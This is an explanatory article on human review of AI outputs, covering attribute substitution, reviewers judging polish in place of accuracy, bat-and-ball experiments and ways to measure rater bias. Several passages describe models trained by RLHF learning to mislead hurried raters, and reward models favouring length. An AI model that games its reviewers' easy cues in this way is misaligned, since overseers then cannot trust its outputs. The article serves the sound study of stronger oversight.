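# Human Review of AI Outputs: When Reviewers Check an Easy Proxy Instead of the Claim

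## What reviewers are asked to judge and what they can see

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, either before somebody relies on it or so that developers can use the verdict to train the system further. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a "human in the loop" as a common recommendation in fields from healthcare to business software, and warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Reliability depends a good deal on whether the reviewer answers the question the organisation asked. That question is often hard, and the reviewer can usually answer an easier, related one instead.

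### A dose and a citation

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a clinic's chatbot how to take methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The chatbot's answer gives a dose in milligrams to take once a day and cites a journal paper. Before the clinic sends the answer, a staff member has to decide whether the dose is right.

It is dangerously wrong, because patients with autoimmune conditions take methotrexate once a week. The UK medicines regulator, in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), counted 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020, and noted that some overdoses had been fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration recently added a boxed warning about this mistake, according to *Prevent Mishaps Involving Unusual Dosing Schedules* from Pharmacist's Letter.

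The right and wrong answers differ by a single word. The reviewer can see at a glance that the answer is clear, confidently worded and referenced, but the correct version would be too. To check the dose, the reviewer has to open a drug reference or the cited paper. Even the paper could mislead, because some cancer regimens call for daily methotrexate, so a genuine article may give a daily dose for a different disease.

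The reviewer has to judge whether the dose is right, which is the target attribute. Clarity, confidence and the presence of a citation are easy attributes, which are quicker to judge and may stand in for the target. Psychologists call an easy attribute a heuristic attribute and the switch attribute substitution, a term that goes back to a 2002 chapter by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, *Representativeness Revisited*. They define it as assessing the target attribute by substituting a related one that comes more readily to mind. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) calls this "a silent process", a description that rests on decades of experiments. People who substitute understand the question and could repeat it correctly, but they don't notice that they have answered a different one. After glancing at a tidy reference and pressing "approve", the clinic's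 reviewer might sincerely say that they had checked the dose.

Reviewers are more likely to check an easy proxy instead of the claim when they are under load. Load is anything that leaves them too little capacity to judge the claim, such as a short deadline, a long queue, long outputs, divided attention or missing expertise. According to Kahneman, time pressure and a second simultaneous task weaken the slow, deliberate thinking that might correct a first impression. Missing expertise is probably the hardest kind of load to deal with, because extra time does little for a reviewer who doesn't know that methotrexate's schedule is unusual.

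To score reviewers, somebody needs an answer to compare theirs with. A gold label is the answer that the scorer treats as correct. It usually comes from experts working without a time limit, which makes it, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out, too expensive to collect on a large scale. Say the clinic has gold labels for 200 chatbot answers, and 20 of the answers contain a wrong dose. A reviewer rejects 12 of those 20. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, is 12/20, or 60%. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 8/20, or 40%. It always equals one minus the catch rate. (Wen and colleagues use the term "false positive rate" for it.)

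Accuracy alone would hide most of this. A reviewer who approved all 200 answers unread would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. The catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%, so it should be reported with the share of correct answers wrongly rejected. If the clinic's reviewer also rejects 5 of the 180 correct answers, 183 answers go out and 8 of them are wrong, about 4%. Patients and managers experience that 4% error rate, and the 40% miss rate becomes visible only when someone compares the approvals with gold labels.

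### Where the reviewing happens

Three kinds of review matter here, and they differ in what becomes of the verdict.

Some reviewers rate or compare answers so that developers can train a model on their choices. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on it. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict what people would pick, and can then score new answers. Developers adjust the original model to produce answers that score higher. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it in imitation of that person. Training directly optimises only the score. One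 variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In another, developers let an AI system supply part of the feedback.

The target attribute is not always obvious in rating tasks. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes asking raters for evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true, from giving them some authority to settle how a system should behave. Choosing the more elegant answer is a valid response to "which answer do you prefer?" but a mistake if the question was which answer is true. Coyne also describes a role in which raters extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. Gold labels written by the designers fit that role, and agreement with those labels shows that a rater thinks like the designers, but not necessarily that the rater is right.

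Other reviewers sign off a draft before anyone uses it. Examples include the dose case and doctors' letters or financial summaries drafted by software. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives AI reviewers a task of this kind that a human analyst would recognise. They check a brief that lists revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. One of the nine figures may look correct but come from an earlier period, belong to another company or have two digits swapped.

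The task also comes with a price list, which makes the economics of checking unusually plain. A lookup costs 3 minutes and a missed error costs 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, against an expected saving of 600 minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft contains an error. A full check pays once that chance exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that, a reviewer who declines to look up every line is spending their time sensibly. (The sum assumes that a full check always finds the error, and that the reviewer knows the error rate. In most offices nobody does.)

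Some reviewers make fast yes-or-no decisions about posts or the actions of AI agents. A content moderator has to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, which may depend on whether the author is using a slur or quoting one. The moderator can see the slur at once but needs longer to understand the context. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and it may stop to ask its user for permission. The target attribute is whether the step is safe and serves what the user wanted. Mitchell and colleagues argue that to judge this properly, an approver has to assess each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, goals and earlier actions, and that current interfaces do not support this. The approver can easily judge whether the request looks like earlier ones. Repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue",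 in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Errors that look like substitution

A wrong approval alone is not enough to identify its cause. People often confuse attribute substitution with four other ideas that come up in discussions of bad review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, and omission, where nobody acts because the system gave no prompt. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that experts are prone to it as well as novices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able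 to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override an output. Automation bias depends on the suggestion coming from a machine, whereas substitution, in which the reviewer judges an easier property than the one in question, can happen with any source. A pharmacist who approves an AI's paragraph because it is polished, and would approve the same paragraph from a junior colleague, is substituting without any special deference to automation. The two can also occur together, as when a reviewer accepts an output because "the system is usually right", which both defers to the machine and replaces the claim with something easier to judge.

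Careless clicking differs from substitution because the reviewer has not judged anything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, separates the two in its description of supervisors with more work than they can handle, who approve or reject some submissions in batches with little or no examination and judge others by signals other than content, such as the applicant's reputation. Batch approval is careless clicking, while judging by reputation is substitution, or at least a deliberate version of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for raters, between responses from people who hold no opinion, which carry no signal, and judgments that people build on the spot from whatever features stand out. Careless approvals are unrelated to how good an answer looks, but substituted ones favour the answers that look best,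 so a model trained on them can learn to produce answers that look good.

On-screen activity does not show which of the two took place. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being busy in a review from evaluating the work, since a person can keep prompting and approving while attending only to whether the agent has finished or the program runs. It also distinguishes people who knowingly skip a check on a low-stakes task from people who realise only afterwards that they never made one. Substitution in the strict sense occurs mostly in the second group. A reviewer who relies on the citation for lack of time knows they are taking a risk and could in principle report it to a manager, but one who believes they checked the dose does not know there is anything to report.

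A reviewer can also examine the right thing and still get it wrong. In the dose case, a conscientious reviewer might open the cited paper, find that patients took methotrexate daily, and miss that they had cancer. This reviewer made an honest error while trying to answer the right question, so the remedy is a better reference source or more knowledge of pharmacology. The line between such an error and a failure to check is not always clear. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* discusses a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people make a mistake even after opening enough information to expose it. A log of opened pages would count that as a check, but whether it was one depends on what the reviewer took in.

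Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audit in *‘Improving ratings’*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a related example. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a reward model may learn to use length as a feature, in which case selecting for high scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

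Substitution happens within one person's judgment, even if nobody has optimised the text for anything. Goodhart's law requires optimisation but can operate without a human reviewer, as when developers train a model on the questions of a public test. Both occur in RLHF if raters judge truth by fluency, because their approval is then a flawed measure of truth and training makes that measure a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists tuning towards raters' preferences among the ways a score comes to measure the optimisation process instead of the underlying ability.

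### When an easy attribute is good evidence

Easy attributes still have some value. Mitchell and colleagues worry that users will take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, but they call such shortcuts practical. Kahneman gives the example of judging how far away mountains are. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a good cue to distance, and people use it without thinking. The cue makes mountains seem too near on very clear days and too far on hazy ones. Observers know what the weather is like and could allow for it, but they mostly do not.

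For written work, the equivalent of blur is polish. A human author who gives an exact dose and a relevant reference has usually had to look something up, so polish is some evidence that an answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often right answers are polished than wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose 90% of all answers are right, and that among answers by human authors, 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones are well written and referenced. Then about 96% of the polished answers are right, against about 56% of the unpolished ones, so a hurried reviewer should look hardest at the unpolished answers. If a chatbot is right equally often but polishes everything, 90% of its polished answers are right, which is what the reviewer would have assumed before reading any of them. Polish then no longer helps the reviewer decide which answers to check,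 even though reading them feels the same as before.

An easily checked attribute stops being useful when the person or model producing the output can supply it whether or not the output has the quality being judged. A language model can state a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one. Training may make this worse by selecting for features that raters like. Some errors don't affect such attributes at all, such as two transposed digits in an otherwise impeccable brief.

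Some checks are also easier than others, so a hurried reviewer has some choice about how thoroughly to check. Seeing that an answer has a citation takes a second. Confirming that the cited paper exists takes a short search and rules out an invented reference, but it does not show that the paper supports the claim. To check that, someone has to read the relevant passage, and in the methotrexate case they have to read it with the patient's disease in mind.

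## Experiments on answering an easier question

Most of the evidence for attribute substitution comes from short puzzles and questionnaires that psychologists gave to students and online volunteers. Almost none of it involves AI, and participants had little at stake. But puzzles give experimenters control that they rarely have in offices or clinics. The experimenters know the right answer, can change a single word of the question, and can make participants hold other information in memory while they think.

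### The theory and how to test it

Kahneman and Frederick set three conditions for attribute substitution. First, the target attribute must be hard to access, meaning its value takes effort to bring to mind. Second, a related attribute must be easy to access, either because people assess it automatically, as they do similarity and liking, or because something has just brought it to mind. Third, the person's slower thinking must not reject the substitution. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may notice how easily they can recall quick break-ups and report that impression as a percentage.

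Kahneman calls fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. He counts each of these errors as a double failure, because System 1 produced the wrong answer and System 2 did not catch it.

Kahneman and Frederick recommend testing for substitution with what they call the heuristic elicitation design. One group judges the target attribute of a set of items, another group judges the suspected easy attribute of the same items, and the experimenter compares the two sets of answers. A match is weak evidence of substitution if the two attributes are correlated, so the experimenter needs items on which they differ.

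Kahneman's Nobel lecture retells the classic example, from 1973. He and Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent but uncreative, likes tidy systems, and makes corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

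Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so resemblance and estimated field size correlated at -.65. They also told the third group that the sketch was written when Tom was in high school and was based on personality tests of doubtful validity. Anyone who discounted the sketch should have ranked the fields by size, and their ranking would then have correlated negatively with resemblance. Instead, likelihood and resemblance correlated at .97.

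That figure compares group averages over nine fields, so it does not prove that every student judged by resemblance. Kahneman answers that the averages were widely spread. If the students had ranked the fields very differently from one another, the averages would have bunched in the middle.

The second well-known case concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Some respondents ranked eight descriptions of her present life by probability, and others ranked them by how well they resembled her. The descriptions included "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. Yet 89% of those ranking by probability put it higher. So did 85% of those ranking by resemblance, for whom it was a sensible answer. The two groups'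 average rankings correlated at .99.

The Tom W. respondents knew enough statistics to do better. Kahneman and Frederick open their chapter with a similar case, a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, including several who had written statistics textbooks. Those surveyed trusted small samples too much, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. Statistical knowledge does help when the question reminds people to use it. In a version of the Linda problem that offered only the two critical descriptions, errors fell steeply among people with statistical training but stayed common among those without it.

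People who answer an easier question may also ignore something that should matter. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman attributes this to people responding to the image of a typical bird, which is the same however many there are. In another study, patients rated the overall unpleasantness of a colonoscopy. Their ratings correlated at only .03 with its length, which ranged from 4 to 66 minutes, but at .67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end. These studies look at whether judgments change when the target changes but the easy attribute stays the same. The same method could be applied to reviewers by changing whether a claim is true while keeping it equally polished.

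### What respondents might have meant

These people may have answered the question as they understood it. Kahneman concedes that this objection may hold in some cases. Tversky and Koehler asked people for the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games and later for the relative strength of the teams, and the two sets of answers correlated at .99. People could reasonably read a question about who will win as a question about who is stronger.

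He does not think this explains the Tom W. result, because he argues that educated people do not take probability to mean similarity. He adds an example from vision, where the question is hard to misunderstand. Two drawings of a horse are the same size on the page, but perspective makes one seem farther away. When asked for the sizes on the page, people report that the farther horse is larger, because they cannot help seeing depth.

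The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of this research, argues that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech. Fewer people make the Linda error when experimenters ask how many out of 100 women like her are bank tellers. Kahneman replies that such wording brings the logical rule to mind in time to override the first impression. He denies that this explanation is circular or able to fit any result, because psychologists have independent evidence about what makes rules come to mind and can use it to predict which wordings should help. The dispute matters in practice because a rater who takes "better" to mean "better written" needs clearer instructions, while a rater who means to judge truth but ends up judging style needs a different remedy.

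Gigerenzer also argues that simple cues are often accurate. People who are asked which of two foreign cities is larger can do well by choosing the one they have heard of, because large cities get mentioned more. Kahneman and Tversky had called heuristics "quite useful" in 1974, so the disagreement is largely about how often heuristics fail. Kahneman and Tversky designed the Tom W. and Linda problems so that resemblance would mislead, which makes the problems good for detecting a substitution but unsuitable for estimating how often substitution does harm.

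One famous result has held up less well. In 1988 Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to .66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman concluded that people often answer a question by substituting something they have just been thinking about. However, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of question order in 2005 and found much smaller effects, as did later replications. The first question on a form therefore may not strongly influence the answers that follow. There is better evidence that people substitute attributes they assess without prompting, such as resemblance.

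### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs *x* cents, the bat costs *x* + 100, so 2*x* + 100 = 110 and the ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that people tend to answer 10 cents because $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and 10 cents seems about right for a ball. The essay also cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of people solved the problem.

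De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, compared the bat-and-ball problem with a control version in which the obvious subtraction gives the right answer. In the control version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and students are asked how much the banana costs. Of 248 students, 98% solved the control version and 21% solved the standard one. All but one of the 195 wrong answers to the standard version were the same. Careless slips would have produced a range of answers, but these students gave the answer that would be correct if the bat simply cost $1.

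Not everyone accepts that the 10-cent answer is a substituted intuition. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* argues that impressions vary from person to person, so if nearly everyone writes exactly 10 cents, they have probably subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 and stopped there. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* also calls the usual story of an unchecked intuition an oversimplification. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd describes an experiment by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick that also points to subtraction, and notes their observation that people often know how they arrived at 10 cents.

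If that is right, Kahneman's "silent process" is a poor description of this puzzle. People know which sum they did but do not realize that the question called for a different one. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a claim after confirming that the cited paper exists could describe that check accurately without realizing that it did not test whether the claim was true.

### Memory load and deadlines

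If slower thinking catches these errors, people should catch fewer when their minds are busy. Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2014), in *The unbearable burden of executive load on cognitive reflection*, tested this with 183 students in Barcelona. Before reading the problem, some students saw a pattern of dots on a three-by-three grid for 0.9 seconds and had to remember it until they had answered. The light load was three dots in a column, and the heavy load was four scattered dots. Each student got either the standard problem or the control version.

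On the standard problem, 23% of people answered correctly with no load, 16% with the light load and 3% with the heavy one. Accuracy on the control version stayed between 97% and 100%, so the dots did not lower scores merely by stopping people from reading properly. More than nine in ten errors in every condition were the intuitive answer, so the load did not make people guess either.

The percentages come from small groups. Six of 26 students solved the standard problem without a load, 6 of 37 with the light load and 1 of 30 with the heavy load, and the trend is only just statistically significant (p = .039). More than three-quarters of the students with nothing to memorise got the problem wrong, so the heavy load did not create the error, although it eliminated most of the few correct answers. Likewise, giving reviewers more time can restore only the corrections they would have made without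 time pressure.

Deadlines seem to have a similar effect. In experiments from 2000 that Kahneman cites, Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies. People tend to rate what they like as both useful and safe, and this tendency grew stronger under time pressure. Kahneman also lists less obvious handicaps, including being in a good mood and, for people who are at their best in the morning, working in the evening.

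Shtulman and Young (2023) report in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that people verify counterintuitive true statements, such as "bubbles have weight", more slowly and less accurately than closely matched statements that agree with intuition. A deadline that leaves ample time to check ordinary claims may therefore be too short for surprising ones.

Newer experiments use memory load and deadlines to separate people's first answers from their considered ones. *Adieu Bias* describes a method in which participants memorise a pattern, read a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, then answer again after thinking for as long as they like. Researchers still disagree about how many correct answers people already give at the first attempt. When Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers came without visible reflection,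 depending on the problem, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end. Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. The Barcelona result supports them, because having to memorise four dots should not have reduced the number of correct answers if those answers needed no reflection.

*Slower is not always better* uses response times to argue that unwillingness to think plays only a limited part in these errors. Some people think for a while and still answer 10 cents.

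### Warnings and hints

In 2023 Meyer and Frederick published 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly about the bat and the ball. Many of the studies tried to get people to think again. (They usually raised the prices to $110 and $100, which makes the tempting answer $10 and the right one $5.)

*Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* lists several of the attempts. Meyer and Frederick warned one group that the problem was "trickier than it looks". They told another that the answer was not $10 and offered a second try. They suggested that a third group consider whether the answer could be $5. Each attempt raised the number of correct answers, but most people still got the problem wrong. According to Byrd, nearly half of the online participants stuck with $10 even after learning it was incorrect.

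The only hint that brought most people to the right answer told them that the answer was $5 and asked them to write the number 5 in the blank. Even then, 23% got it wrong, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome* reports that 18% still answered $10, so the other 5% presumably wrote something else. Some of these people were surely not reading, so they are a better example of carelessness than of substitution.

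Meyer and Frederick sort respondents by whether they need a hint and whether it helps. The "reflective" solve the problem at the first attempt, the "careless" say 10 but find the answer once they hear that 10 is wrong, and the "hopeless" cannot or will not work it out even then. A manager's reminder to be careful helps only reviewers who could do the task but had not tried, so its usefulness depends on the size of the careless group. The results suggest that this group is smaller than one would hope. Meyer and Frederick write that the people most in need of deliberation "benefit little from whatever additional deliberation can be induced".

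Rewording a problem can have a much larger effect. Participants were told that 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, and were asked what share of people smoke. Only 7% answered correctly. When the question gave the men's rate as 3 in 30, 49% did. People tend to average whichever numbers differ. In the first version, they average 10 and 30 and get the wrong answer, 1 in 20. In the second, they average 3 and 1 and get 2 in 30, or 1 in 15, which is right if there are as many women as men. The second group may therefore have done better without thinking any more carefully than the first.

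### Noticing a substitution and correcting it

Kahneman argued that people who answer an easier question in place of a harder one do not notice the substitution, and that when they do notice, they adjust the answer or drop it. Later experiments have complicated both claims.

De Neys and colleagues also found that students who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control version, which did not invite substitution. The researchers concluded that people who err sense that something is off and are not "happy fools". *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports the same for a task closer to proofreading. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Those who missed the wrong name were nonetheless less confident in their answers, even when they had little chance to deliberate. How well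 people did depended partly on how closely the wrong name was related to the right one. A reviewer could miss "daily" in place of "weekly" in an AI's draft in much the same way.

A drop in confidence is a weak signal, and the person may not know what the doubt is about. Most of the people who answered $10 in Meyer and Frederick's studies said they were 100% sure. This is compatible with a drop in average confidence, because a minority with doubts is enough to lower the average. But a form that asks reviewers how sure they are would miss the errors of the many who feel no doubt.

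Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, studied what people do once they have reason to think they are wrong. In their first experiment, 1,210 people solved ten trick problems and then, without warning, got the same problems again with their earlier answers shown. In one problem, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and people have to name the fifth. Many people answer Nunu, but the correct answer is Mary.

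People who took a second look without a hint or a bonus corrected 13% of their errors on average. A hint identifying the most common wrong answer as wrong raised this to 23%. Marginal Revolution had raised the question of whether people would do better at the bat-and-ball problem with money at stake. Here a bonus of 10 pence per correct answer made little difference, raising the rate from 13% to 16% without the hint and from 23% to 27% with it. On the problems they had first got wrong, people who took a second look without a hint or a bonus became 7 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although they had corrected few of the errors. A second review by the same person may therefore increase confidence more than it improves accuracy.

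The second experiment, with 1,753 people, removed the difficulty of finding the right answer by having participants choose between it and the tempting one. In the second round, some of them learned which answer was correct and read an explanation of why. They corrected 95% of their errors, compared with 21% among those who saw no explanation. This result is more encouraging than Meyer and Frederick's finding that some people would not write 5 even when a hint gave it as the answer, though that hint did not explain why 5 was correct.

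Sirota and colleagues then made switching answers more laborious by having some participants sort ten words by length and number of vowels each time they switched. With the explanation on screen, the correction rate fell from 95% to 85%. Participants in this group mostly cited the time and mental effort as their reason for leaving errors uncorrected. Those who had seen no explanation instead said they did not believe they had made a mistake.

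The researchers explain the drop with a model in which people multiply the chance that effort will produce a right answer by what that answer is worth to them, then subtract the effort required. A reviewer deciding whether to look up figures in a financial brief makes the same kind of calculation, except that these participants already knew they were wrong. Many review systems require similar extra effort to act on an error, because approving takes one click while rejecting means writing a reason or redoing the work.

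## How to tell substitution from other errors

The wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem shows which calculation people did, but an approval rarely shows how the reviewer reached it. The reviewer may have judged the prose, clicked without reading, or checked the claim and misunderstood it. To tell these apart, investigators have to look at many decisions and work out what makes approval more or less likely.

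### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

Suppose two reviewers go through the same 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewer A approves every fluent answer, which includes 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Reviewer B checks each claim and correctly judges 79% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Right answers approved (of 800) | Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Accuracy | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
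|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who judges fluency | 760 | 30 | 79% | 18% |
| B, who checks the claim | 632 | 158 | 79% | 6% |
| Someone who approves everything unread | 800 | 0 | 80% | 20% |

A and B have the same overall accuracy, which is lower than that of someone who accepts every output without reading it. Reports of reviewers' accuracy should therefore give separate figures for right and wrong outputs. Here, A judges 95% of right outputs and 15% of wrong ones correctly, while B judges 79% of each correctly. B rejects 168 right outputs to A's 40, but A's review only reduces the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 20% to 18%.

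Averages can hide this in real data too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. When people worked with one kind of AI assistance, the accuracy of three-person panels hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5% without it. On questions that the AI model got wrong when working alone, however, the panels' accuracy was 20.6% with assistance and 36.7% without. Better results on the other questions masked the difference. (The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of it.)

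A low catch rate is still not enough to identify its cause. Someone who approves 85% of answers at random would catch 15% of the errors, as A does.

### A simple model of a rating

One way to separate the possibilities is to write a reviewer's rating as a sum:

rating = *a* × target + *b* × easy attribute + noise

Here *a* is how much the rating rises when the answer is right instead of wrong, and *b* is how much it rises when the answer has the easy attribute, for example when it is fluent instead of clumsy. Each is measured with the other attribute unchanged. Noise covers everything else, including slips. In substitution, *a* is near zero and *b* is large. For a reviewer who clicks carelessly, both are near zero. For a reviewer who checks the right thing but makes honest mistakes, *a* is well above zero and *b* is small. The load hypothesis is that *a* falls as load rises. The easy attribute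 will then decide more of the outcomes even if *b* stays the same, because correctness counts for less.

Investigators can estimate the noise in reviewers' judgments by asking them the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Inconsistency like this could come from carelessness or from responses of similar quality. But consistent answers don't prove that reviewers checked the claim. Reviewer A would be consistent because a fluent answer is still fluent three days later. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also pass a repeat test. To detect that, investigators have to find out how raters understand the instructions.

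Reviewers may approve fluent answers more often than clumsy ones because fluent answers are right more often, so a difference in approval rates is weak evidence of substitution. In the example, 930 of the 1,000 answers are fluent, and 82% of those are right, compared with 57% of the other 70. Reviewer B ignores fluency but would still approve about 68% of the fluent answers and 54% of the rest. Conversely, Reviewer A seems to respond slightly to truth, approving 10 percentage points more of the right answers than of the wrong ones, but only because more of the right answers are fluent.

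The usual remedy is to compare fluent with clumsy answers separately among right answers and wrong ones, which is roughly what a regression with both attributes does. B then no longer seems to prefer fluent answers, if the gold labels are correct. But if one label in ten is wrong at random, the apparent preference returns, and B will approve about 40% of the fluent answers labelled wrong and 28% of the clumsy ones. This is because a third of those fluent answers are actually right, compared with about an eighth of the clumsy ones.

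Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Swimming pool deaths rise on days when shops sell more ice cream, because heat increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link. When they controlled instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make this worse because the false link becomes easier to detect. A company with a million ratings and mediocre gold labels could therefore wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that its raters reward style for its own sake.

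### Changing one attribute at a time

Experimenters can avoid much of this by breaking the correlation themselves. For the methotrexate answer, they could write four versions, combining a weekly or daily dose with polished or clumsy prose, and show each reviewer one at random. Comparing polished and clumsy versions with the same dose gives *b*. Comparing weekly and daily versions with the same polish gives *a*.

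Both comparisons are needed. If reviewers approve the polished daily dose more often than the clumsy daily dose, polish has influenced them, but they may have checked the dose as well. If they approve the daily dose as often as the weekly one, the dose has not influenced them, perhaps because they clicked without reading or looked the dose up in an unsuitable source. If polish has a large effect and the dose has none, that is good evidence of substitution, although reviewers who thought the question was about the writing would produce the same result.

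It is hard to change an answer's style without also changing its accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims to get wrong. The researchers therefore labelled a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates, and concluded from these that raters missed more errors in assertive answers.

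Rewriting existing answers has similar side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that a language model asked to make a negative film review positive would usually correct the typos too. They therefore have the model rewrite the review as positive, then rewrite that version back to negative, and compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute under study. They demonstrated the method on reward models. To use it with human reviewers of factual claims, someone would also have to confirm that both rewrites preserved the facts. Some attributes cannot be fully separated from truth. The prompts in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for comparing vague and specific answers specify roughly equal length, but a vague answer still makes fewer claims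 that could be false.

In a simpler manipulation, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters noticed, and scored it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters formed a first impression of overall quality and judged the individual errors by it, which would be substitution. Inattention does not explain the result, since the raters had spotted the mismatch.

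Experimenters can also make the opposite comparison by planting errors in otherwise unchanged text. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the final conclusion wrong but left the reasoning above it intact. Participants judged an estimated 71% to 81% of the correct answers correctly, depending on length, but only 25% to 54% of the wrong ones. They did worse than chance on the short and long wrong answers, although they could have caught the errors by checking the conclusion against the reasoning.

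This suggests a low *a*, but the right and wrong conclusions belonged to different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. Every answer had the same kind of step-by-step explanation, so we cannot tell from the experiment what participants judged instead of correctness. Friedman and colleagues also report that people caught most errors in medium-length answers, but seven errors spread over three lengths are too few to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

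### Asking separate groups

Investigators who cannot alter the outputs can adapt Kahneman and Frederick's separate-groups design. Hosking and colleagues had one group rate the overall quality of answers, a second mark errors in them and a third rate their assertiveness. With separate groups, rating an answer's assertiveness could not influence the same person's rating of its quality. The assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at .68.

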